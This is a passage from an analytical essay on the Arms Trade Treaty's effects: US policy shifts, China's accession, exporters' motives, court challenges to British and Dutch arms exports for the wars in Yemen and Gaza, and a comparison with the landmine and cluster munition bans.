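Biden's policy was easier to undo than a treaty would have been. In April 2025 Trump rescinded it and reinstated his own from 2018, which gave more weight to business and much less to human rights. On 6 February 2026 he issued an executive order titled "America First Arms Transfer Strategy". It gives priority to building up American production and to partners that have invested in their own defence, and it directs officials to draw up a catalogue of weapons for sale. Abramson and Klare (2026), in *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry*, found no mention of human rights in it. The order sets up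 a group to monitor how buyers use American weapons, but Abramson and Klare expect the group to focus on preventing diversion and pay little attention to abuses by the buyer. According to the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*, the order supplements the 2018 policy rather than replacing it.

Ratification might not have prevented this shift. A president could have withdrawn from the treaty, or stayed in and interpreted "overriding risk" very generously. But an administration that stayed in would have had to defend that interpretation to other parties, and the prohibitions in Article 6 would have applied regardless of the president's policy.

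### China joins

China abstained in the April 2013 vote and acceded in July 2020, a year after the American notice. Its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, used the occasion to complain about "a certain country" that had abandoned its international commitments.

Bromund and Mosley argue that China joined the treaty to win applause at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic and had no intention of changing what it sold. They describe such treaties as having two layers, the written text and the norms around it. A government can satisfy the text without changing its policies much. The restraint that Western supporters hope for comes from the norms, which depend on public criticism that a dictatorship can ignore. In their view, China would never have joined a treaty that could stop its sales.

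Their strongest example is Myanmar. According to a 2022 UN report they quote, the military's use of jets against civilians was so widely reported that China "had the requisite knowledge", and its continued deliveries were a "probable violation" of the treaty. They also report that China supplied Ethiopia with drones and missile systems during the war in Tigray, despite credible accusations of mass killings by government forces. Their case on Venezuela is weaker. It concerns anti-ship missiles, and they concede that the sales did not break the prohibitions in Article 6. The armoured vehicles they mention in Mozambique arrived before China joined the treaty, and their later evidence is a promise of closer military cooperation.

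The timing of China's accession and Zhang's speech support the claim about motives. Bromund and Mosley's claim that the treaty can't affect China is harder to accept, because they infer it partly from China's decision to join. Governments can misjudge how much a commitment will affect them, or accept some restrictions in return for a better reputation.

Supporters hoped that membership would give others a standard to hold China to. Control Arms called the accession an opportunity to improve transparency and accountability in Chinese export controls. In the Myanmar report, a UN investigator applied the treaty to China, which nobody could have done before China joined in 2020. Bromund and Mosley cite the report as evidence of the treaty's failure, but it is also an example of the accountability supporters hoped for.

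There is less evidence that the accusation changed anything. China keeps its annual reports private, so outsiders can't use them to check its sales. SIPRI estimates that China's exports grew by 11 per cent between the two periods and that 61 per cent of them went to Pakistan, but these figures don't show whether Chinese officials refused a particular buyer.

Anna Macdonald, a former director of Control Arms, argues in an essay for the Stimson Center that the treaty has most of its effect outside its official meetings, through lawsuits, parliamentary scrutiny and the press. The lawsuits Macdonald lists are in Canada, Brazil and several European countries. Chinese campaigners have no comparable way to take their government to court over an arms sale. For China, a standard is useful mainly to foreign critics, who have far less power over a Chinese export licence than a judge in The Hague has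 over a Dutch one.

### Russia, India, Israel, Türkiye and the Europeans

Russia has neither signed nor joined the treaty. Its exports fell by 64 per cent between the two periods, which George and colleagues attribute largely to smaller deliveries to Algeria, China and Egypt. As a result, less of the arms trade is now outside the treaty, but the treaty did not cause the fall, and a recovery in Russian exports would reverse the improvement.

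India matters to the treaty mainly as a buyer. It was the second-largest recipient of major arms in 2021–25 and is not among the 25 largest exporters. During the negotiations it wanted a ban on arming non-state groups, which the United States would not accept. The treaty's leading supporters were willing to lose India to keep the United States, the political scientist Jennifer Erickson writes in her reply to reviewers of her book (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 14*, 2017). The United States signed the treaty but disowned its signature within six years. Although India has not joined, the treaty still covers some of its purchases, because France, which supplied 29 per cent of its imports, must assess each export. Russia and Israel, which together supplied 55 per cent, have no such duty under the treaty.

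Israel and Türkiye have signed the treaty but not ratified it. Israel's arms exports grew by 56 per cent, to 4.4 per cent of the world total, and Türkiye's grew by 122 per cent, to 1.8 per cent. Türkiye is also one of five known suppliers of drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft to Sudan's armed forces in 2021–25. The others are Belarus, Iran, Kyrgyzstan and the United Arab Emirates, and none of the five is a party to the treaty. The treaty may have deterred its members from supplying this war, but it's at least as likely that governments willing to send arms had avoided joining. SIPRI also warns that secrecy makes such transfers hard to trace.

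The large European exporters, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, all joined the treaty. Together they accounted for 26 per cent of the world's arms exports in 2021–25, and each sold more than in the previous five years. Italy's exports grew by 157 per cent, and well over half of them went to the Middle East. The treaty added little to these countries' obligations under the EU's binding export criteria, which still applied to Britain when it joined. In August 2026 an EU representative told the treaty's conference that member states judge licences against those criteria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026).

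This makes the treaty parties' 42 per cent share of world arms exports less impressive. EU members account for about 27 points of it, and Britain for another 3.4. The other parties among the top 25 exporters together account for less than 12 per cent of world exports, and nearly half of that comes from China.

### Why exporters join

In *Dangerous Trade*, Erickson (2015) set out to explain why exporters accepted rules that could reduce their sales. The book combines export statistics for 22 leading suppliers between 1981 and 2010 with 67 interviews, mostly in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Officials said they wanted other governments to see theirs as responsible. They remembered the praise that states had won by supporting the landmine ban, and before 2009 they did not want to be grouped with the United States, then the treaty's most prominent opponent. European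 officials found it especially hard to oppose rules that Britain had endorsed. Many doubted that the rules would do much to reduce conflict or abuse.

Erickson found some signs that the worst human rights abusers received a smaller proportion of small arms in the mid-2000s, but the pattern disappeared under closer statistical analysis. Governments were more careful about individual sales where campaigners were active and could get information about exports, because a scandal was more likely. A government could therefore win credit abroad for supporting the Arms Trade Treaty and still approve a doubtful sale if it thought nobody at home would notice.

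Joshua Busby, a reviewer in the 2017 discussion, objected that eighteen of the interviews were in Belgium and only five in the United States, the largest exporter. He also pointed out that the export data end before the treaty existed, so they test compliance with earlier, looser standards. He suggested a more self-interested motive, that governments may have wanted their competitors to face the same rules. Erickson answered that officials expected the rules to reduce their sales, and that companies mostly backed the treaty after their governments had decided, to keep some influence over the text. Control Arms' former campaigners remember British arms makers as much more willing partners, though both accounts rely on people explaining their own past decisions.

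Another possibility is that states join because they already comply. In international relations theory, this would explain why compliance with treaties generally looks good, because governments choose treaties that require little change. Saldner tested this idea in *Determinants of Treaty Adoption* (2016), a master's thesis at Leiden University that covered 156 states when the treaty had 84 parties. One measure was the share of each exporter's sales that went to governments with poor records on "physical integrity rights", such as freedom from torture and arbitrary killing.

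That share made no difference to whether a state signed, but a large difference to whether it ratified. With other factors held at their averages, the model's estimated chance of ratifying was 87 per cent for an exporter that sold nothing to such governments and 12 per cent for one that sold only to them. Democracy was the most consistent predictor of signing, while a good human rights record at home was a better predictor of ratifying. Countries that imported large quantities of arms and countries in tense regions tended to stay out of the treaty. None of the exporters that spent more than 2.3 per cent of national income on their armed forces had ratified. These included the United States, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye.

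These results are only suggestive. The model for exporters covers 62 countries. Many early ratifiers were European states with good human rights records, EU export rules and neighbours that favoured the treaty, so it is difficult to tell which of these factors mattered. South Korea and Ecuador, both in the group of heavy military spenders, have since joined.

The two studies are fairly consistent with each other. Signing commits governments to little, so they can do it for their reputation whatever they sell, but ratifying brings legal duties that governments may prefer to avoid if they sell to buyers the treaty could rule out. The two largest powers don't fit this pattern. The United States said it already met the treaty's standards but didn't ratify because senators and gun owners opposed it. China joined even though it sells to some of these buyers, and the treaty lets it judge its own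 exports and report on them in private.

The United States, Russia and China all stayed outside the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The milder Arms Trade Treaty did gain one of them as a member, China, but only seven years after the vote, when joining offered China an easy contrast with Washington. The United States stayed out even though it had got most of the wording it wanted. Before weakening a text for a powerful state, future negotiators would be wise to find out whether its legislature is likely to ratify the result.

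## Arms for the wars in Yemen and Gaza

In March 2015, three months after the Arms Trade Treaty took effect, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen, using aircraft and bombs supplied largely by the United States and Britain. Israel's war in Gaza followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Plenty of public evidence showed how the buyers used their weapons in both wars. Campaigners took arms-exporting governments to court, and judges had to decide how far they could question a minister's view of the risk.

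### British licences for Saudi Arabia

Britain became a party to the treaty in 2014 and kept supplying the Saudi air force with combat aircraft, bombs and missiles. As reports of strikes on Yemeni markets and hospitals accumulated, the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a London group that wants to end the arms trade, asked the High Court to stop the sales.

CAAT relied on Britain's published licensing criteria. The first criterion required ministers to refuse any export that would breach the Arms Trade Treaty, but the case depended on the second. It required them to refuse if there was a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the items in a serious violation of international humanitarian law. That wording came from the EU's export rules and was older than the treaty.

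In a judicial review like this one, judges ask whether the minister followed the rules and reasoned in a way that a sensible decision-maker could. They don't decide for themselves whether the risk exists. The High Court found for the government in 2017. On 20 June 2019 the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on one point, because officials had not tried to determine whether past coalition strikes had broken the laws of war. They had relied instead on their close contacts with the Saudi forces, and on Saudi training and assurances. The judges held that a minister could not rationally assess the risk of future violations without at least trying to find out about past ones. They sent the decision back to the government without ruling that the sales themselves were unlawful.

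The government then promised not to issue new licences to Saudi Arabia and its partners for weapons they might use in Yemen. Companies could keep delivering under existing licences. Officials issued a few new licences by mistake, and the trade secretary, Liz Truss, apologised to the court.

On 7 July 2020 Truss announced that licensing would resume. Officials had examined the strikes one by one and treated "possible" violations as actual ones. Truss concluded that these were "isolated incidents" that happened at different times and for different reasons, and that they did not amount to a clear risk. In the next three months the government approved about £1.4 billion of military exports to Saudi Arabia. CAAT sued again, and in June 2023 the High Court ruled that Truss's conclusion had been rational. The judges heard much of the evidence in closed sessions, which CAAT could not attend.

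The 2019 ruling made officials do work they should have done from the start. It held up new licences for about a year, but there is little sign that it reduced sales for longer than that. The treaty played only a small part, because Britain would have applied the same "clear risk" test without it.

### F-35 parts from a Dutch warehouse

Eight partner countries, led by the United States, produce the F-35 combat aircraft. Britain and the Netherlands are partners, and Israel is a customer. A warehouse in the Netherlands stores American-supplied spare parts and sends them to countries that fly the aircraft. In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a general licence with no end date, which let the warehouse supply Israel without a separate licence for each delivery (Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*).

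After October 2023 the minister reviewed the licence and decided to keep it. Three NGOs, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, challenged the decision in court. They lost in December 2023 but won on appeal on 12 February 2024. The appeal judges found a clear risk that Israel would use F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza, and gave the government seven days to stop the deliveries. The government obeyed but appealed, because it believed the judges had taken too little account of the principle that the State should determine foreign policy, according to the Dutch government's *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts* (2024).

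Ministers also looked for a way to resume deliveries. In a 2024 letter to parliament, the Dutch government noted that the appeal court would in principle allow a new licence if Israel was at war with other countries or armed groups in the region, provided it did not use the aircraft in Gaza. The government thought Iran's attack on Israel had met the first requirement, but the deliveries did not restart.

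On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court set aside the appeal ruling. It first concluded that a government has no duty to review an existing licence when circumstances change. Article 7(7) of the Arms Trade Treaty only encourages governments to do so, as does a clause that the EU later added to its export rules in response to the treaty. The court's independent legal adviser had concluded that there was a duty, based on the treaty, the EU rules and the Geneva Conventions together.

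But the minister had chosen to conduct a review, and the court held that a review must apply the binding criteria. If the minister finds a clear risk of serious violations, the exports must stop, and other interests may not be weighed against that risk. The NGOs could rely on these rules in court because the rules exist partly to protect civilians. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025) explains that the appeal judges should have ordered the minister to assess the risk instead of doing it themselves. The minister now had six weeks to do so, and the NGOs could challenge the result.

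Under the ruling, a government that reviews an old licence faces a strict test, which it may avoid by leaving the licence alone. This matters most for open-ended licences like the Dutch one, which can outlast the circumstances in which a minister approved them.

Pijnenburg and colleagues predicted that the exports would stay banned unless something like a ceasefire changed the situation. A ceasefire came a week after the ruling. Dutch ministers told parliament in a letter, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), that one month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last, and they kept Israel excluded from the licence. A second review in mid-May 2026 had the same result, according to the government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026), and the next was due within six months.

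This is the clearest case in either war of a rule changing what a party exported. The Dutch government told the court it wanted to keep supplying the parts, and stopped because judges ordered it to. Both the treaty and EU rules counted in court, because a Dutch decree forbids licences that would breach the country's international obligations. But the judges used the EU's test of "clear risk". The treaty's threshold of "overriding risk" might have let the minister argue that Israel's security outweighed the danger.

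### The British exemption

On 2 September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 export licences for Israel. The Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law, and that there was a clear risk that its forces might use British equipment in serious violations. This reasoning also applied to parts for the F-35, but the government exempted those for the Global Spares Pool, a shared stock that supplies every country flying the aircraft, including Israel.

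The Court of Appeal's *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State for Business* (2025) quotes the advice behind the exemption. The Defence Secretary had warned that Britain could not cut off only Israel without disrupting the whole programme, and that even a brief disruption "would have a profound impact on international peace and security" and damage American confidence in Britain and NATO.

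Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, had sued over all the licences in December 2023 and now focused its case on the exemption. It argued that supplying the pool broke Articles 6 and 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty and the Geneva and Genocide Conventions. In June 2025 the High Court rejected the claim without deciding whether the exports broke the treaty.

A treaty has no force in British courts unless Parliament has written it into domestic law, and Parliament had not done so with the Arms Trade Treaty. Al-Haq argued that judges could still consider the treaty through the licensing criteria, under which ministers must not breach it. The High Court held that the government had made an exception to the criteria for the F-35 parts, which ministers may do if they announce it to Parliament, so the court had no domestic rule against which to test the decision. In November 2025 the Court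 of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal.

GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, a statement from the legal network that supported the case, says that no further court challenge is possible and notes that the judges never found the exemption compatible with humanitarian law. A minister could therefore find a clear risk, export the parts anyway, and avoid a ruling on the treaty by openly setting the usual policy aside.

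Al-Haq says its case contributed to the September 2024 suspension, according to Gulf Daily News' *Court rejects NGO's challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*. The case was pending at the time, and ministers knew they would have to defend their decisions. But a new government had taken office that July and begun its own review, so it's difficult to say how much the lawsuit mattered.

British policy has since become stricter without a court order. Eichner (2026) reports in *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens* that by September 2026 the government had blocked more than 80 licences. That total includes both suspended licences and refusals of new applications, with no value given for either. Under a new "double lock", officials must consider both humanitarian law and Britain's position on the legality of Israel's presence in the Palestinian territories. Direct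 exports of F-35 parts to Israel remain suspended, but the spares pool is still exempt.

Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, has suggested that Britain follow the Dutch and mark parts as not intended for Israeli aircraft. But in the Dutch government's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD)* (2025), ministers told parliament that the Netherlands still exports parts to other F-35 countries. When parts are exported for new aircraft, nobody knows which country will receive them, and the finished aircraft may not be delivered for several years. In these cases, Dutch officials assess the country that builds the aircraft. The British and Dutch governments have both stopped direct supplies to Israel but still export parts that may end up there.

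### Spain, Slovenia, Canada and Belgium

Spain adopted the broadest restrictions of these four countries. Its government said it had approved no new arms exports to Israel after October 2023. In September 2025 it issued a decree banning military trade with Israel in both directions, though the cabinet can make exceptions in the national interest. The decree's title describes the measures as against "the genocide in Gaza". Slovenia banned arms exports, imports and transit on 31 July 2025, saying that the EU was too divided to act. It had already stopped granting export permits because of the war, so the ban changed little in practice.

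Both were political decisions that governments put into national law. A ban on all military trade with one country also goes further than the treaty, which requires governments to assess particular exports but not to stop buying from anyone.

Canada's restrictions have a closer legal connection to the treaty. When Canada joined in 2019, it changed its export law to require the minister to refuse a permit if there is a "substantial risk" of the harms the treaty lists. Canada stopped approving new permits for Israel in January 2024. That March, the House of Commons passed a non-binding motion against further arms exports, and in the summer the government suspended about 30 existing permits. It presented these steps mainly as a policy on Gaza. The law also has a large gap. Most military goods going to the United States need no permit, so Canadian parts can reach Israel inside American weapons.

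In Belgium, the regions control arms exports. Wallonia suspended two licences for gunpowder in February 2024, shortly after the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocide in Gaza. After NGOs sued, a Brussels court ordered the Flemish government in July 2025 to stop a container of parts for Israeli armoured vehicles.

All four countries are parties to the treaty and their decisions are consistent with it, but the treaty didn't necessarily cause them. Public anger over Gaza, the case at the International Court of Justice and existing export laws could have produced most of the same restrictions without it. Canada is the most likely exception, because the treaty is the reason its export law contains a mandatory test.

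### Does the treaty make arms sales respectable?

Stavrianakis argues that a key effect of the treaty has been to make Western arms sales look legitimate. *Legitimizing liberal militarism* (2015) reports that the American and British governments defended their exports as moral and responsible during the negotiations. They could also say that their national controls were already stricter than anything the treaty would require. A government criticized for a sale can then answer by describing its licensing system. The debate shifts from whether to arm that buyer to whether officials followed the procedure, and the sale continues.

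Her evidence comes from the two governments' statements in the negotiations and from two kinds of arms transfer. The first is transfers to Egypt, which she uses to show how talk of strict regulation shielded sales from scrutiny. The second is trade among Western countries, which campaigners and diplomats have rarely treated as a problem, although it supplies the armed forces that fight many Western wars.

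Stavrianakis (2018), in *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, extends this argument to what the negotiators left out. A 1994 UN development report proposed phasing out military aid, listing weapons that nobody should transfer, and taxing arms sales to pay for peacekeeping, but the treaty does none of these things. It also does not cover weapons that governments buy from their own factories or weapons that civilians own. Stavrianakis compares the treaty with earlier efforts to control arms in the colonies, where humanitarian aims mixed with the interests of the imperial powers. In her view, the campaign's idea of "human security" became another form of militarism, one that accepts war and preparation for war as long as they respect humanitarian law.

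Some scholars who support the treaty share part of Stavrianakis's concern. She cites Christine Chinkin and Mary Kaldor, who value the treaty's humanitarian rules but think governments also need to reduce their weapons stocks and ban the production of more.

The British cases support her argument in two ways. In 2020 the government responded to criticism over Yemen by adopting a more thorough procedure, and then approved a large volume of sales. The main exemption in its Gaza policy protects a supply chain among allies, the kind of trade she says escapes attention. The judges accepted that keeping this supply chain intact was a good reason to depart from the licensing policy.

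It's harder to show that legitimising these sales was a *key* effect of the treaty. Britain had armed Saudi Arabia for decades before 2013 and already described its export controls as strict. Stavrianakis's evidence shows how governments use the language of responsibility, but attributing an effect to the treaty would also require evidence that they sold more, or faced less opposition, because they had joined. In the Netherlands, the government's claim to have responsible rules helped its opponents, who asked judges to enforce those rules.

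### A standard for other people to use

Campaigners reply that the treaty gives people outside government a standard they can hold ministers to. Control Arms' *Activity Report* for 2025 describes a discussion of Yemen at that year's treaty conference, in which participants stressed the "significant role of litigation in taking forward accountability". The coalition has also asked parties to the treaty to examine how they use International Court of Justice rulings and UN human rights experts' findings when they apply Articles 6 and 7.

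How useful this standard is in court depends on national law. The Dutch decree allowed judges to consider the treaty, but British constitutional law prevented judges there from doing so. CAAT, which has litigated over arms exports in Britain for years, complained in its statement on the Al-Haq decision that only the government can now decide when it should comply with international law. Parliament could change this by writing the treaty's tests into the law on export licences. Because of the Al-Haq judgment, that reform matters more to campaigners in Britain than a clearer definition of "overriding risk".

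Members of parliament can ask about the treaty without a judge's permission, though ministers may refuse to answer. In November 2025 a Dutch MP asked for the full F-35 assessment so that parliament could check it. Ministers declined, saying it contained information that could harm Dutch relations with other countries. They confirmed that the treaty and the EU rules governed their decision, but MPs could not see how ministers had applied them.

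Critics can also raise controversial arms sales at the treaty's annual conference. According to SIPRI, the treaty remained a forum in 2025 for hard discussions about arms reaching Israel and the warring parties in Sudan. Varella (2025), in *Time to Put People and the Planet Before Profits*, reports that several delegations spoke about Gaza at that year's conference, but considered the outcome far too weak for the circumstances. The conference cannot order an exporter to stop, so criticism there matters mainly if it embarrasses a government.

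Stavrianakis uses the treaty in this way herself. In *Arming Ukraine*, an essay written after Russia's full-scale invasion, she says that Western states violated the treaty by arming the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, which left them little standing to defend a rules-based order against Russia. She also writes that the treaty "is what states make of it". Such an accusation has force because the states had accepted the rule. The two sides can agree on this and still disagree about whether governments' use of the treaty to defend arms sales has mattered more than critics' use of it to attack them.

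### Why the effect is hard to measure

Neither of the two statistical studies of exporters described earlier gives a convincing estimate of the treaty's effect on arms transfers. Erickson's sales data end before the treaty existed, and Saldner's thesis doesn't test whether joining it changed what states sold.

A better study would measure how each exporter's sales to abusive governments changed after it joined the treaty, and compare that with the change among exporters that stayed out. Suppose sales fell by 20 per cent among the parties and 15 per cent among the other exporters. Researchers could then credit the treaty with at most 5 percentage points of the fall, and only if both groups' sales would have changed by the same percentage without it.

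There are good reasons to doubt that they would have. Many early joiners were EU members that had been bound by the "clear risk" test since 2008. In Saldner's model, states that sold little to abusive governments were also more likely to ratify, so the two groups differed before the treaty could affect either. If buyers refused by a party turned to an exporter outside the treaty, sales by outsiders would rise, and the gap between the groups would look like restraint even if the buyers received as many weapons as before.

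Delivery records add to the difficulty. They can lag years behind the decisions to allow the deliveries, because aircraft contracts take a long time to fulfil. They also omit sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. A study of licences could include refusals, but many governments don't publish them.

States outside the treaty sometimes show restraint. In May 2024 the United States paused a shipment of about 3,500 heavy bombs to Israel because it feared their use in the crowded city of Rafah. Laura Boillot of Article 36 described the episode at the United Nations launch of the ATT Monitor's 2026 report. The restriction applied only to the 2,000-pound bombs, and the government later reversed it. If a party to the treaty had done the same, the treaty's supporters would probably have cited it as evidence that the treaty worked.

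Trends in war are also a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Researchers in Oslo counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since 1946, and civilian deaths in conflict also rose that year. The treaty has not brought general peace, but these figures can't show how many conflicts there would have been without it. Wars begin for many reasons besides the supply of weapons.

Even a refusal that the treaty clearly caused might not change the course of a war. In the Al-Haq case, the High Court said that British F-35 parts did not create the grave risk to life in Gaza and that suspending them would not remove it. This describes a real limit on what one exporter can achieve alone, though it was also partly a convenient argument for a government that wanted to continue exporting, since every supplier of a shared aircraft could say the same. The Dutch ban ended deliveries from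 one warehouse, but Israel could still get parts from other countries in the programme.

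## The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions cover objects that outsiders can find and count. The effects of the Arms Trade Treaty are hard to measure, and one reason is that its central rule governs decisions officials make in private. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and can kill people decades later. Supporters of both bans wrote the treaties they wanted and accepted that the United States, Russia and China would not join.

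### Leaving the consensus forums

In the mid-1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines had two obvious places to negotiate, the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament, and both worked by consensus. In May 1996 the CCW produced only the protocol that restricted mines without banning them. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), a paper on the Thai foreign ministry's website, says that the United States, France and Britain preferred the Conference on Disarmament.

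In October 1996, Canada hosted a strategy conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished landmine ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts, although they had not yet agreed on any of its articles.

Governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 at meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Brussels and Oslo. Those that had not endorsed a total ban could only observe. At the final conference in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle any point, so no single government could block the text. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The other delegations refused and adopted the treaty without American support. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect on 1 March 1999.

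The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of NGOs, campaigned for the treaty banning landmines and helped write it. Kamnerdrat describes how members challenged armies' claims that mines were militarily necessary, and used field data from Cambodia to show that most victims were civilians. NGOs circulated legal drafts at the early meetings and criticised government proposals as the talks went on. In France, Handicap International stirred up public anger over civilian injuries, which helped persuade the government to support the Ottawa process. Elections also helped by bringing new governments to office in Britain and France in the spring of 1997.

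Norway used the same method ten years later. In November 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, a few months after Israel had fired them in large numbers into southern Lebanon. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. The treaty opened for signature in Oslo that December and took effect on 1 August 2010.

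Supporters of this ban could also point to harm already done. Between 1964 and 1973, American aircraft dropped around 270 million submunitions on Laos. About 30 per cent failed to explode, leaving an estimated 80 million on the ground, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). The national clearance agency has deactivated just over two million explosive items of all kinds since 1996.

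The willing states still had to compromise with one another. Several were military allies of the United States, and the Dublin text lets parties fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions. It also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy, aims at a single target and can disable itself. These concessions went to governments that intended to join, whereas the arms trade negotiators made many of their concessions to governments that never joined.

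### What the two treaties require

The cluster munitions ban forbids the same acts as the mine ban, from development to use, with similar small exceptions. The mine ban does not prohibit anti-vehicle mines. Its parties must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. Parties "in a position to do so" must help care for mine victims and return them to work and ordinary life.

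The cluster munitions ban gives parties eight years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear contaminated land, according to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Its duty towards victims is stronger than the landmine ban's. Each party must assist victims in its own territory, including the families and communities of people killed or injured. The Arms Trade Treaty has no equivalent to any of these duties, so an exporter that approves a sale has no duty under it to the people the weapons later injure.

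### What the parties have done

Detailed figures come from the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor, annual reports by the coalitions that campaigned for the bans. The coalitions want the treaties to succeed, but their reports also name parties that break the rules.

The mine ban had 162 parties in late 2026. By the Landmine Monitor's count, 94 states have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two parties have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia. The number of countries and other areas with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

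Clearance has been slow, though. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that only five parties had finished since 2014, and that 26 of the 32 with current deadlines had been clearing mines for at least twenty years. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying stockpiles, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still had mines to destroy in 2025.

The cluster munitions ban has 112 parties. Forty-two of them have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, a total of 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million submunitions. No party has any declared stock left to destroy, and only six keep live weapons for research and training. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German edition of the Monitor's findings, also reports that only about half of the parties regularly submit their annual reports. That reporting rate is no better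 than the Arms Trade Treaty's.

Sources disagree on how many countries have finished clearing cluster munitions. An official paper for the treaty's 2026 conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) states that 18 of the 28 parties that reported being affected have declared completion, while the Monitor counts only 11. Just one party, Bosnia and Herzegovina, completed the work during the last five-year plan. The mine clearance charity MAG (2026) reports that nine more could finish by 2031 if donors pay for it. That funding is uncertain, because the American freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted clearance in several regions and other donors have also made cuts.

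The best evidence that the ban on cluster munitions has changed behaviour is that Human Rights Watch (2026) found no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the treaty in 2008. The United States, Britain and France dropped 61,000 cluster bombs on Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and the United States and Britain used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, according to The National (2026). Britain and France have since joined the ban and fought other wars. Cluster munitions were used in Mali, a party to the treaty, in May 2026, but investigators could not establish who used them.

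### Casualties

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 in 2024 and the most since 2020. About 84 per cent were civilians. The 2024 total was 9 per cent higher than the 2023 total, according to Handicap International's *6 279 victimes de mines en 2024* (2025).

These totals alone are a poor test of the ban, because they include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the mine ban does not cover, and many victims in countries that never joined. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025, so two non-parties accounted for half of the world total. In Syria, many of the victims were civilians returning home after the war.

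The count for factory-made anti-personnel mines alone is more worrying. These mines, which governments met in Ottawa to ban, killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Improvised mines, many of them laid by armed groups, caused the most casualties in 2024, with 2,077.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, an increase of nearly 240 per cent in a year. Ukraine had 927 of these casualties, and neither Ukraine nor Russia belongs to the treaty banning these weapons. New attacks caused 946 of the casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, which is also outside the treaty. Old submunitions caused the other 117.

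### Can a ban restrain states that never joined?

Campaigners hoped that the bans would also work through stigma. A ban attaches shame to the weapon itself, rather than only to some uses of it, as a regulatory treaty does. Once most governments have renounced a weapon, any government that uses it has to explain why. Its allies may refuse to store the weapon or let it cross their territory, banks may stop lending to the manufacturers, and officers may plan without it to avoid trouble. This can happen whether or not the government has ratified the ban. Kamnerdrat describes the Ottawa campaign as turning mines from a "military necessity" into a "humanitarian taboo".

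Some evidence suggests that this happened. Global Rift reports that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines. In 2025 the Landmine Monitor listed only 12 countries that made mines or reserved the right to, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be producing or developing them. The United States was not on the list. In December 2025, 25 states outside the cluster munitions treaty voted for a UN resolution supporting it. Such a vote requires little of a government, but governments that saw nothing wrong with the weapon would have had no reason to cast it.

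The timing makes it harder to credit the Mine Ban Treaty's stigma for restraint among countries that never joined. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty was signed. Early campaigning may have caused both the American decision and the treaty. It's also possible that countries outside the treaty refrained from using mines because they were not fighting wars in which mines would have helped them much.

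A better test of stigma is whether it restrains states that have not joined a ban when they think they need the weapon, and the evidence mostly suggests it does not. Russia has laid anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar's army has increased its use of mines, and North Korea and Iran have laid them along their borders. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions, and three Iranian cluster munition attacks on Israel killed at least eight people.

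Thailand belongs to the mine ban but never promised to give up cluster munitions. In July 2025 it accused Cambodia, another party to the mine ban, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. Thailand then used cluster munitions against Cambodia in the same conflict. Neither government wanted a reputation for using mines, but Thailand was willing to use cluster munitions, which are also indiscriminate.

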